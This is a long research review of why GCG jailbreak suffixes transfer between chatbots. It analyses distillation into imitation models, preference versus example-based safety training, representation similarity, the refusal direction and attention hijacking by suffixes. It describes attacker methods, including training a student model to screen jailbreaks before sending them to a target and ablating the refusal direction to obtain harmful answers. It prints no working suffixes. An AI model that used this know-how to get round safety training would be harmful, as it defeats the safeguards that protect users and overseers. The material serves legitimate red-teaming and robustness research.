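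A common teacher is therefore not enough for reliable transfer, even between models of the same design. Using more source models made a much larger difference. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B alone gained 1.3 points on GPT-3.5 and those optimized on Vicuna-13B alone gained 4.0, but suffixes that had to work on both gained 37.3. Both Vicunas imitate ChatGPT, so imitation alone does not explain the difference. The likely reason, also suggested for the 2023 run with Guanaco, is that a suffix that must work on several models relies less on the quirks of any one. The features the two Vicunas share could still come from ChatGPT, but they could equally come from Llama 2 or from chat training in general.

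### What transfer could not elicit

Hayase and colleagues also tested how well transfer alone works when the attacker wants one exact text, using AdvBench's 574 harmful strings. GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna-13B produced none of the strings when transferred to Vicuna-7B. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B also failed every time on Vicuna-13B, Mistral and Google's small Gemma 2 model.

The success rate was 38.8% when the attacker could query Vicuna-7B during the search and used Vicuna-13B only as a guide, and 79.1% when Vicuna-7B was its own guide.

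Attacks that try to make a model reproduce an exact string transfer badly, as earlier targeted attacks on image classifiers did. A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any of many complying answers, but reproducing a string requires the right token at every position, so a suffix that is slightly off for the new model fails completely. The 2023 transfer results are therefore about getting a model to comply, and they don't mean that an attacker can control what it writes.

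An attacker who can query the target model has less need for an imitation model. Hayase and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text, and got the model to output 79.6% of the strings for at most ten cents each and 86.0% for at most twenty. They guided the search with a local copy of the base Mistral 7B language model, which has had no chat or safety training. About 28% of the strings needed no search, because repeating them in the prompt was enough to make GPT-3.5 continue them.

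The attack depended on token probabilities from OpenAI's API, and OpenAI restricted access to them twice. Around September 2023 it stopped reporting probabilities for tokens supplied in the prompt, and in March 2024 it closed the workaround that the researchers had used. As of May 2024, the attack was still possible but significantly more expensive. These restrictions do not affect a suffix that an attacker optimizes on an open model and pastes into a proprietary chatbot.

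### Safety training by example and by preference

Meade and colleagues divide chatbots into two groups by how their developers taught them to refuse. The first group is Vicuna, Koala, Guanaco, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5, whose developers fine-tuned them on example answers. The second group is two Gemma, two Llama 2 and two Starling models, whose developers used preference optimization for safety, either RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers without training a separate reward model.

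The second method, preference optimization, plausibly gives firmer refusals because it also lowers the probability of the complying answer. Training on examples makes a refusal more likely after prompts like those in the data, but doesn't show the model which answers are bad. GCG works by raising the probability of a complying opening, so it should have to raise that probability more in a model whose training lowered it.

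The results mostly agree with this. After 100 steps of GCG, the gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, but at least 40 points on the models from the first group that Meade and colleagues compared. Some of those models seemed safe until someone attacked them. For example, Saferpaca-7B, which is Llama 2 fine-tuned on ordinary instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of plain requests on average across five test sets. But GCG jailbroke it quickly, and suffixes from other models often worked on it.

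The two groups are not as far apart as the paper's wording suggests. These are the average gains when the researchers tested suffixes on the model they came from:

| Trained on examples | Gain | Trained on preferences | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 65.3 | Gemma-2B | 50.7 |
| Guanaco-13B | 60.0 | Gemma-7B | 44.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 54.7 | Starling-7B-α | 40.0 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 53.3 | Starling-7B-β | 32.0 |
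| Vicuna-13B | 41.3 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 29.3 |
| Koala-7B | 40.0 | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 4.0 |

The two groups average about 52 and 33 points, but they overlap, since Gemma-2B was easier to break than Vicuna-13B by this measure. Calling preference-trained models "extremely hard to jailbreak" fits Llama-2-13B-Chat but hardly fits Gemma. The groups differ much more in how they respond to suffixes optimized on other models. On Gemma-7B, every suffix from outside the Gemma family gained less than three points, while suffixes optimized on Gemma-7B itself gained 44.

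The models in the table also differ in size, data and the effort their developers put into safety, so the comparison can't show that the training method is the cause. To isolate the method's effect, Meade and colleagues added an experiment to their 2025 revision. They trained two versions of the same small model (1.3 billion parameters) using the same dataset of human preferences, one on example answers and the other with DPO. The DPO version gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests (2.8% compared with 8.3%), but GCG broke both versions equally fast and about equally often.

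Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work well, and they accept that factors other than the method may matter. That is a fair reading, but the preference-optimization explanation still has no controlled result to support it. The safer conclusion is that thorough safety training protects against suffixes, and that the developers who trained most thoroughly happened to use preference optimization.

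### A student that copied Llama 2's refusals

Meade and colleagues also built their own imitation model to test whether the student would inherit its teacher's resistance to suffixes. They fine-tuned the base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on single-turn ShareGPT conversations, with answers supplied by Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The student learned to refuse plain requests almost as reliably as its teacher. Across the five test sets, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of these requests, compared with 0.0% for the teacher, 12.0% for Vicuna-7B and 20.4% for Koala-7B. But it was less resistant to GCG. After 100 steps, the student was among the models on which the suffixes had raised the rate of harmful answers by 40 points or more, while the teacher's rate had not risen.

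The teacher and student had the same pretraining, size and chat format, and behaved nearly the same on ordinary harmful requests, so the difference must come from the last stage of training. A student trained on its teacher's answers to normal questions gets no examples of how the teacher responds to a request followed by gibberish. It can therefore match the teacher on every prompt a person would write and still respond quite differently to prompts that only an algorithm would produce.

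The distillation hypothesis depends more on transfer in the other direction, from the student to the teacher, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues do not report this rate separately, but they optimized suffixes on 21 source models or groups, including the student, and looked for the source that transferred best to each target. Even the best source gave almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, so suffixes from the student hardly worked on it.

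This is strong evidence that imitation alone does not make suffixes transfer. The student started from the same pretrained weights as its teacher, so in one respect it was a closer copy than Vicuna was of ChatGPT.

The result is weaker evidence on whether imitation helps transfer, because Llama 2 is a hard target. If suffixes from an unrelated model fell 30 points short of having any effect on Llama 2, and imitation brought them 10 points closer, the measured success rate would be zero in both cases. On a weaker target, the same 10-point gain would be visible. The experiment also used only three suffixes from the student.

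### How much the target's training explains

The rival explanation accounts for several facts that the distillation hypothesis has trouble explaining. Llama 2 resisted suffixes optimized on every other source model, including its own student, and in *HarmBench* it mostly resisted suffixes optimized partly on itself. Claude 2's near-zero attack success rate in 2023 seems to fit the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude 2 on preferences, which is enough to explain why Vicuna suffixes failed on it without also citing the lack of a source model trained on Claude's outputs.

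Transfer between Koala and Vicuna also suggests that the target's own resistance affects how well suffixes work. Suffixes from Vicuna-7B gained 25.3 points on Koala-7B, while suffixes from Koala-7B gained nothing on Vicuna-7B. Both are LLaMA-family models that learned from ChatGPT's conversations, but any resemblance between them is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference alone. Koala was less resistant to begin with, answering 32% of the plain requests compared with Vicuna's 8%. Suffixes from nearly every source model worked on Koala to some degree, even those from Gemma-2B, which is not closely related to it.

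But the target's training does not fully explain the results. OpenChat learned from example answers, which should have made it an easy target, yet suffixes from every source except the Starling models gained less than ten points on it. Suffixes from the Starling models, which are OpenChat models with further preference training, gained 38.7 and 58.7 points. In the opposite direction, OpenChat's suffixes gained 54.7 points on Starling-7B-α, more than the 40.0 gained by Starling-7B-α's own suffixes. No source outside this family gained more than ten points.

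So a preference-trained model can be vulnerable to suffixes from a close relative and resist nearly all others. This relationship differs from the one in the distillation hypothesis because Starling inherited OpenChat's weights and did not merely copy its answers. Even so, inherited weights were not always enough for the attack to transfer, since OpenChat's suffixes did not make attacks on Starling-7B-β any more successful.

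The rival explanation accounts least well for GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human preferences, so if the training method determined resistance, both should resist. Suffixes optimized on the two Vicuna models gained 37.3 points on GPT-3.5 and nothing on GPT-4. OpenAI may have trained GPT-3.5 less thoroughly, leaving it vulnerable despite the method. Or GPT-3.5 may have been vulnerable because so many open models had learned from its answers.

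The gains on GPT-3.5 from single source models give little support to the second possibility, that training on ChatGPT's answers made a model a good source of attacks on GPT-3.5. The imitation models Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Koala-7B produced gains of 1.3, 4.0 and 5.3 points. Guanaco-7B, whose developers did not set out to copy ChatGPT, produced a gain of 22.7 points, although Guanaco-13B produced only 1.3. The best single source was Starling-7B-β, with 28.0. Starling is hard to classify, because its training used GPT-4's rankings of answers and OpenChat, the model it was built from, had learned from ChatGPT conversations. Each source had only three suffixes, so these figures can't establish that Guanaco-7B is a better source than Vicuna.

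## Experiments of 2025 that distil a target model and measure transfer

In June 2025, Angell and colleagues reported an experiment similar to one Zou and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. They trained three open chatbots (the students) on answers from three others (the teachers) and compared how well attacks transferred from student to teacher before and after training. Transfer rose in all three cases, even though the teachers had answered only harmless questions. But the teachers were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and suffixes optimized on the students still scored low against the largest teacher.

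Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) later published the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under the new title *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They argue that a jailbreak transfers when two models represent text internally in similar ways.

### Measuring representation similarity

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca data and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers. These lists usually differ in length between models, so the researchers couldn't compare them number by number and instead compared which instructions had similar activations within each model.

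For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the nearest activations and drew an arrow to each. The arrows form a nearest-neighbour graph. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of arrows for two models, their representation similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

This is the number of arrows found in both graphs divided by the number found in at least one.

Here is an invented example with four prompts, one neighbour each instead of 100, and activations that consist of a single number.

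| Prompt | Position in model 1 | Nearest prompt | Position in model 2 | Nearest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0 | cake | 0 | cake |
| Cake recipe | 1 | bread | 1 | bread |
| Poem | 5 | song | 2.5 | cake |
| Song | 6 | poem | 4.5 | poem |

Three arrows are the same in both models, and only the poem's arrow differs. Counting both versions of the poem's arrow, there are five different arrows, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Multiplying every position in model 2 by ten would not change the result, because it depends only on which neighbours are chosen.

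With 100 neighbours per prompt, a similarity of 0.28 means the two models share about 44 of them on average, and 0.42 means about 59. If neighbours were picked at random, the models would share about one.

The researchers used harmless prompts so that their measure of similarity would not depend on how a model refuses. When Angell (2026) presented the work in February 2026, a listener objected that Llama before and after refusal training would have almost the same representations of such prompts but completely different refusals. Angell agreed that one could construct such cases, but replied that harmless prompts give a weaker form of similarity, which makes any correlation with transfer a stronger result.

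### Similarity and transfer across 20 models

In the first part of the study, which involved no training, Angell and colleagues tested 20 open chatbots on the same 10,329 prompts. The chatbots came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers made the prompts by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Most of the strategies were readable role-plays, rewordings or encodings, but two added fixed GCG suffixes from earlier work.

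Each model answered every prompt ten times, which makes about two million answers. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The researchers call the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's *strength* on that model and the highest its *success*. Repeated sampling matters because the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five. Because success is the highest of ten scores, it is not comparable with attack success rates based on one answer per prompt, and neither are PaLM 2's best-of-eight rates from 2023.

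The researchers then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on a source model predicts its success on a target model. They counted a jailbreak as working if its success score was at least 0.5, and computed the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the target. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if two prompts that work on the target had source strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, and two that fail had 0.7 and 0.2, the working prompt would be stronger in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC would be 0.75.

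All pairs of highly similar models had a high AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs did too, and Angell said in his talk that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. The correlation was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

AUROC measures ranking, so a high value does not mean that many attacks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, and they were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be a perfect 1. This may explain an apparent conflict with Meade and colleagues' results. Their Llama 2 student started from the same pretrained weights as its teacher and was probably very similar to it by this measure, yet suffixes optimized on it hardly worked on the teacher. The listener's example of Llama before and after refusal training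 is nearly the same case.

The researchers also averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer, which hides differences like the one between Koala and Vicuna, where suffixes transferred in only one direction. Models from the same family were more similar to each other than to models from other families, as one would expect if they share training data. They probably also share much of their safety training, which could explain the correlation. Angell acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for something else, so his group went on to change it deliberately.

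### Training students on another family's answers

Each of the three students had a teacher from a different model family. The researchers trained each student to reproduce its teacher's answers to the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca data, updating all of the student's weights in a single pass.

The researchers never sent the teachers a harmful request. An attacker querying a commercial model might also avoid sending one, because the vendor could notice and close the account. Angell said that a student trained only on harmless answers stops refusing altogether. To prevent this, the researchers collected each student's own refusals of AdvBench requests before training and mixed 5,120 of them into the data. Nothing the students learned from their teachers therefore came from examples of the teachers refusing.

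Vicuna most likely learned to refuse from ChatGPT, whereas the student models of 2025 were finished chatbots that could already refuse before distillation. In that respect they took less from their targets than Vicuna did, which makes any effect on transfer more notable.

Similarity between student and teacher rose in all three pairs, mostly early in training. The largest rise was from 0.28 to 0.42, when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen was trained on the answers of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These gains are substantial, since similarity rarely exceeded 0.5 between any two of the researchers' 20 models, but they may be somewhat inflated. The researchers measured similarity on the first 10,000 of the Alpaca instructions also used in training, so unless they held some out, the student had already been trained on the teacher's answers to those prompts.

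Distilling one Llama 3 model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest that a smaller model can match a larger one only as far as its capacity allows, and that models in the same family are often near that limit already because they share training data or because one was distilled from the other. A student from another family has more room to become similar to its teacher. Vicuna was such a student of ChatGPT, but Meade and colleagues' Llama 2 student was not, so their failure to get transfer from it is weaker evidence about Vicuna than it first seemed.

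### Transfer of fixed jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues first measured transfer with the 10,329 fixed prompts. They selected the prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success scores on the teacher. They repeated this at several points in training, with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The average went up for every pair and threshold. Angell called some increases "a little bit marginal" and noted that the increases were larger for larger models.

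The average score on the teacher can rise only because the training changes which prompts pass the threshold on the student. The prompts and the teacher are fixed, so no prompt becomes more effective against the teacher. Suppose three prompts pass the threshold before the training, and they score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on the teacher, an average of 0.6. If the third prompt stops working on the student, it is no longer counted and the average rises to 0.85.

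Something like this happened in one of the pairs with AIM, a role-play jailbreak in which the chatbot plays an amoral character. AIM was very effective on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, with an average strength of almost 0.9, but did not work well on the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. During training, Qwen started to refuse it too, although none of the training examples contained a jailbreak. Losing AIM from the list of strong prompts would by itself have raised the transfer score.

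Meade and colleagues' student copied its teacher's refusals of plain requests but did not become nearly as resistant to suffixes as its teacher. Angell's student became more resistant to AIM, a readable jailbreak, even though its training data contained none of its teacher's refusals. Angell described this only for AIM, however, and warned against drawing any "wild conclusions" from it.

The test with fixed prompts therefore shows that distillation makes a student a better predictor of its teacher's weaknesses. An attacker could use such a student to screen a large collection of jailbreaks privately and send only the most promising ones to the target. The second test is more relevant to the 2023 attacks, though, because those attackers used Vicuna to create new suffixes.

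### Transfer of suffixes optimized on the student

In the second test, Angell and colleagues ran GCG on each student before and after the distillation, searching once for each of the 313 requests, and tried the suffixes on the teacher. As the target text, they used a harmful answer written by the model itself instead of the standard affirmative opening. To get this answer, they disabled the model's refusal direction, a direction in its activations whose strength correlates with whether the model refuses. GCG then searched for a suffix that would make the intact model produce the same answer.

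Some searches did not succeed within the computing budget, so the researchers again counted only suffixes whose strength on the student met a given threshold. Suffixes from the distilled student transferred better than those from the original student in all three pairs and at every threshold.

The paper presents the scores, which are averages of the best of ten answers, as charts. The table gives the range of the vertical axis for the fixed prompts and the highest mark on the axis for the optimized suffixes. These values indicate roughly how high the scores were.

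| Student | Teacher and target | Rise in similarity | Fixed jailbreaks, range of scale | Optimized suffixes, top of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10–0.12 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10–0.12 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 27B | 0.14 | 0.5–0.82 | 0.1 |

According to Angell, the smallest pair improved only marginally in relative terms, the middle pair by almost 50%, and the largest pair by even more. But the largest pair also had by far the lowest scores. Even after distillation, suffixes that worked on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen averaged no more than about 0.1 on Gemma with ten tries each, so the large relative gain is worth little to an attacker.

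Gemma mostly resisted the suffixes, but it was not hard to jailbreak in general, since strong fixed prompts scored at least 0.5 on it. Angell said that suffixes and ciphers transferred less well than persona-style jailbreaks across the study, and that suffixes "are not as transferable as, like, the original paper says they are". Meade and colleagues had come to a similar view in 2024 with other models.

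The order of the three targets is also consistent with much of the transfer rate depending on the target. Training raised the similarity between student and teacher most in the Gemma pair, which still had the lowest transfer rates, so the added similarity fell far short of offsetting whatever made Gemma resistant.

### The missing control

The design improves on the 2023 comparison because the target is the same before and after the training. In the earlier notation, with $a$ for the source's general strength and $d$ for the effect of its relation to the target, subtracting the rate before distillation from the rate after it removes the target's weakness:

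$$R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}} = (a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}) + (d_{\text{after}} - d_{\text{before}})$$

The distillation hypothesis is about the second bracket. The first bracket would be positive if another round of fine-tuning made the student a better source of attacks on any target.

To separate the two, Angell and colleagues could train a second copy of the student on the same 52,000 instructions with answers from an unrelated teacher, then test suffixes optimized on that copy against the original target. If transfer rose just as much, the choice of teacher would not matter. They compared each distilled student only with the same model before distillation. Their within-family runs controlled for similarity and did not address this question.

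Someone at Angell's talk raised the same issue about AIM, asking whether Qwen had learned its new resistance from Llama or would have gained it from any similar fine-tuning. Angell answered that he did not think there was enough evidence to tell. The question applies equally to the suffixes. Some versions of the abstract for *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* describe distillation as "causally" increasing transfer, while the proceedings version uses "systematically". The researchers intervened and transfer rose, so "causally" is defensible for the training procedure as a whole, but it is too strong for the claim that the particular teacher made the difference.

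A teacher-specific effect is still the more likely explanation. The students' representations moved toward those of their teachers, and it would be odd if the teachers' answers had nothing to do with that. But all the training data consisted of answers to Alpaca instructions, and students of different teachers might become more alike simply by training on the same tasks. Two other choices could have favoured the distilled models. The researchers used the best checkpoint from each training run, which would bias the comparison a little if they chose it by its transfer score. They also used an answer in the student's own words as the GCG target, and after distillation that wording probably resembled the teacher's. A suffix that makes the teacher's usual wording more likely works more easily on the teacher, regardless of how similar the two models' activations are.

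That last possibility matters for the explanation in the paper's title. Distillation changes both a student's representations and its visible behaviour, so a rise in transfer could come from either. Similarity levelled off early in training and the transfer scores did not follow the same curve, which gives little support to representations as the cause. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to having measured similarity at only one layer.

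*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a reason to take the behavioural explanation seriously. The paper distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks that alter its internal activations directly. In a simple mathematical setting, two networks compute the same outputs using different representations, so any change to the input affects both networks' outputs identically, but a change to the activations of one is meaningless in the other. This matched the paper's experiments, in which attacks on activations jailbroke the language models they were made for but failed on others. In models that also accept images, such attacks could transfer if the models' internal geometries were sufficiently aligned.

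A GCG suffix changes only the input text, so if two chatbots responded identically to all text, any suffix that jailbroke one would jailbreak the other, however much their activations differed. Transfer therefore does not require similar representations, though similarity may still help to predict transfer between real models, whose behaviour matches only in part.

### Transfer through shared pretrained weights

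*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, December 2025) studies models related by fine-tuning rather than imitation. In its scenario, a company fine-tunes a publicly released chatbot on private data and keeps the result closed. The attacker knows which public model the company started from and has its weights, but cannot query the fine-tuned model.

Tan and colleagues ran GCG on several public models and tested the prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each. In every case, prompts optimized on the model a target was fine-tuned from transferred significantly better than prompts optimized on unrelated models. They counted a prompt only if it worked on both the source and the target.

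This design includes the crossed comparison that the distillation experiment lacks. Each group of targets was most vulnerable to prompts from its own parent. One public model producing the strongest prompts would not explain this, because that model would then have done best against every group. Nor would one group being weak, because every source would then have done well against it. The result is therefore better evidence of a special relation between source and target than any available for imitation.

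The researchers also looked inside the parent model for signs that a jailbreak would transfer. A linear classifier that used only the parent's activations could separate the prompts that also jailbroke the fine-tuned versions from those that did not. Guiding the search with this classifier improved transfer further. The information must have been present in the parent before fine-tuning, so at least some prompts exploit features that survive fine-tuning.

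Shared weights do not always have this effect, as Meade and colleagues' Llama 2 student showed. The order of training may explain the difference. Tan and colleagues' public models already had their safety training, and the targets inherited it along with its flaws. Further fine-tuning also tends to weaken refusals. Meade and colleagues' student and teacher shared only the base model. Meta added the teacher's extensive safety training afterwards, so the attacks were optimized on a student that had not undergone it.

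Inherited weights can explain some of the transfer between the open models of 2023, since Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco were all fine-tuned from LLaMA. They cannot explain the transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, because OpenAI did not build GPT-3.5 on LLaMA. Vicuna's only known link to GPT-3.5 was its training on ChatGPT's answers. *One Leak Away* is a warning mainly for companies that build products on open models.

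### From open teachers to proprietary ones

The 2025 distillation results make the hypothesis of Zou and colleagues more credible. Training a model on another model's harmless answers was enough to improve transfer to that other model, across model families and with GCG suffixes. Vicuna was trained on more varied conversations, probably including many of ChatGPT's refusals, so there is no obvious reason why its transfer to ChatGPT should have improved less.

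Three pairs of models, each trained once with one setting, are too few to estimate how large the effect was in 2023, and size and family changed together from one pair to the next. If imitation had raised transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 by half, as in the middle pair, the 34% success rate of the Vicuna-only suffix would have been about 23% without it. Other causes would then account for most of the transfer, and for most of the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 1, on which the same suffix worked for only 2.6% of requests. The true effect could be much larger or smaller. Angell suspected that the student's size mattered more than the teacher's, which would be important for an attacker whose student will always be smaller than a frontier model.

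An open teacher also lacks the filters around a commercial chatbot. Even if a student perfectly predicted which suffixes work on the chatbot's underlying model, those suffixes would still fail if a filter recognized them.

No published experiment appears to have closed this gap by training a student on a proprietary model's answers and measuring transfer to that same model before and after. The closest is still the December 2023 revision of Zou and colleagues' paper, which used LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs but averaged the results over several targets. Several later groups built suitable students and measured other things:

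- Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. They wanted to know whether the students became safer in other languages, and did not attack o1-mini with what worked on the students.
- A study summarized in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) fine-tuned open models on harmless outputs from safeguarded frontier models. This recovered up to 71% of the gap in harmful capabilities, which concerns what the students can do and not which attacks they share with their teachers.
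- König, Kazmi and colleagues, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, altered the behaviour of two open teachers and measured how much of the change passed to students through harmless data alone. They too looked only at the students.

For closed targets, the closest evidence comes from models with the same developer. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) reports attacks on commercial models that accept images. The researchers paired two of the targets, Qwen-VL-Max and GLM-4V-Plus, with smaller open models from the same companies, and paired GPT-4o with MiniGPT-4, an open model they expected to behave similarly. Attacks transferred better with these pairings than with random ones. Models from one company may share data, weights, methods or outputs, so the result is consistent with an effect of distillation, but the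 experiment did not test for one.

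## How a suffix suppresses refusal, and why that can carry over between models

Researchers who examined the internal workings of open chatbots found that a successful suffix weakens a signal associated with refusal. If refusal depends on a similar signal in most chatbots, text that weakens it in one may weaken it in others. This could explain transfer even when neither model was trained to imitate the other. The evidence within single models is strong, but few of the studies examined the same suffix in more than one model.

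### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chatbots with up to 72 billion parameters. For each one, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

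"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computed the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It did this at every layer, for each template token between the instruction and the reply, and kept the difference that controlled refusal best. That difference points along the model's refusal direction.

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), then $\mathbf{r}$ is (4, 0). The refusal direction points along the first coordinate, so a harmful request with activations (4, 1) has a refusal component of 4. If a suffix changes the activations to (1, 3), the refusal component falls to 1, the average for harmless requests, and the model will probably comply.

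Arditi and colleagues changed the activations directly to test whether the direction causes refusal or merely accompanies it. Removing the component along $\mathbf{r}$ made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This held both for models that learned to refuse from example answers and for models trained with preference optimization. The greater resistance that Meade and colleagues saw in preference-optimized models therefore does not come from a mechanism that the other models lack.

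Arditi and colleagues also tested one adversarial suffix on a small Qwen model with 128 harmful instructions. The refusal component stayed high when they added random tokens, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. According to the second study, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between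 refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The single direction is still a useful measure, but it may miss some of the ways a suffix acts.

### Three quantities that predict success

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used the refusal direction to study many more suffixes in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, on each of four models, and tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimized for. That gives 990,000 pairs of request and suffix per model. For each pair, they measured three quantities:

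- *Refusal connectivity* is the refusal component of the request without a suffix, which is 4 in the example above.
- *Suffix push* is how far the suffix lowers that component. In the example it falls from 4 to 1, a push of 3.
- *Orthogonal shift* is the size of the change in all other directions. The second number goes from 1 to 3, a shift of 2.

They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the suffix works from all three quantities. The table gives the change in the log-odds of success for a one-standard-deviation increase in each quantity, and the share of the variation that the regression explains.

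| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% |

Suffix push has a very large effect in three of the four models. A coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. On Llama 3.2, the coefficient of 1.06 would raise the same chance only to about 3%. The orthogonal shift matters less, and the sign of its effect varies between models.

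On its own, refusal connectivity predicted success only on Vicuna. It became important on Qwen and Llama 2 once the regression also included the push, probably because success depends on how much of the refusal component remains. For example, a push of 3 leaves a refusal component of 1 if the request started at 4, but 3 if it started at 6.

When a suffix optimized for one request, such as a request about fraud, was tried on another, the similarity in meaning between the two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success, and practically none on Vicuna. This fits the idea that suffixes interfere with refusal whatever the topic.

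The large effect of suffix push is less surprising than it looks, because Ball and colleagues chose each refusal direction for its power to control refusal. We would therefore expect a suffix that stops a model from refusing to lower the component along that direction. We can learn from this measurement what a successful suffix does to the model, but not why one string of gibberish works and another doesn't.

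They studied transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen, which come from different companies. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and the effects of the three quantities resembled those within Qwen. So few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 that no effect was significant in that direction. The transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen is the best evidence in the study for transfer without imitation, since neither model was built as a copy of the other, but it covers only one pair of models.

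Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing these quantities would change the success rate. When they had Vicuna reword the requests, wordings with a stronger refusal component were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Rewarding suffix push during the search raised the average success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%, and rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. Each gain comes from the best of six settings, and some of the others did worse than ordinary GCG. The effects are in the predicted direction but small, and all of them concern transfer between requests within one model.

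### How suffixes take over attention

A suffix can lower the refusal component by keeping information from the request from reaching the point where the model prepares its reply. In a language model, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads (units of attention) that contributed most to the refusal direction in the small Qwen model. These heads normally draw on the harmful request, but they drew mostly on the adversarial suffix when it was added.

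Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied this on a larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and 741 harmful instructions. They focused on the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. When they blocked attention from these tokens to the suffix, the jailbreaks consistently failed. Blocking attention from the reply to the suffix made them fail only occasionally.

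To check whether the suffix acts at the template tokens only by making "Sure" a likely first word, the researchers repeated the test with an affirmative opening already in place. Blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes. The researchers also took failed attacks and replaced the attention output at the template tokens with that of a successful attack on the same instruction, which made most of the failed attacks succeed.

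They also measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. If $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ is the sum over all tokens, the suffix's share is

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in \text{suffix}} \mathbf{y}_i\right) \cdot \mathbf{Y}}{\lVert \mathbf{Y} \rVert^2}$$

For instance, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's share is 12/16, or 75%, and the request's share is 25%.

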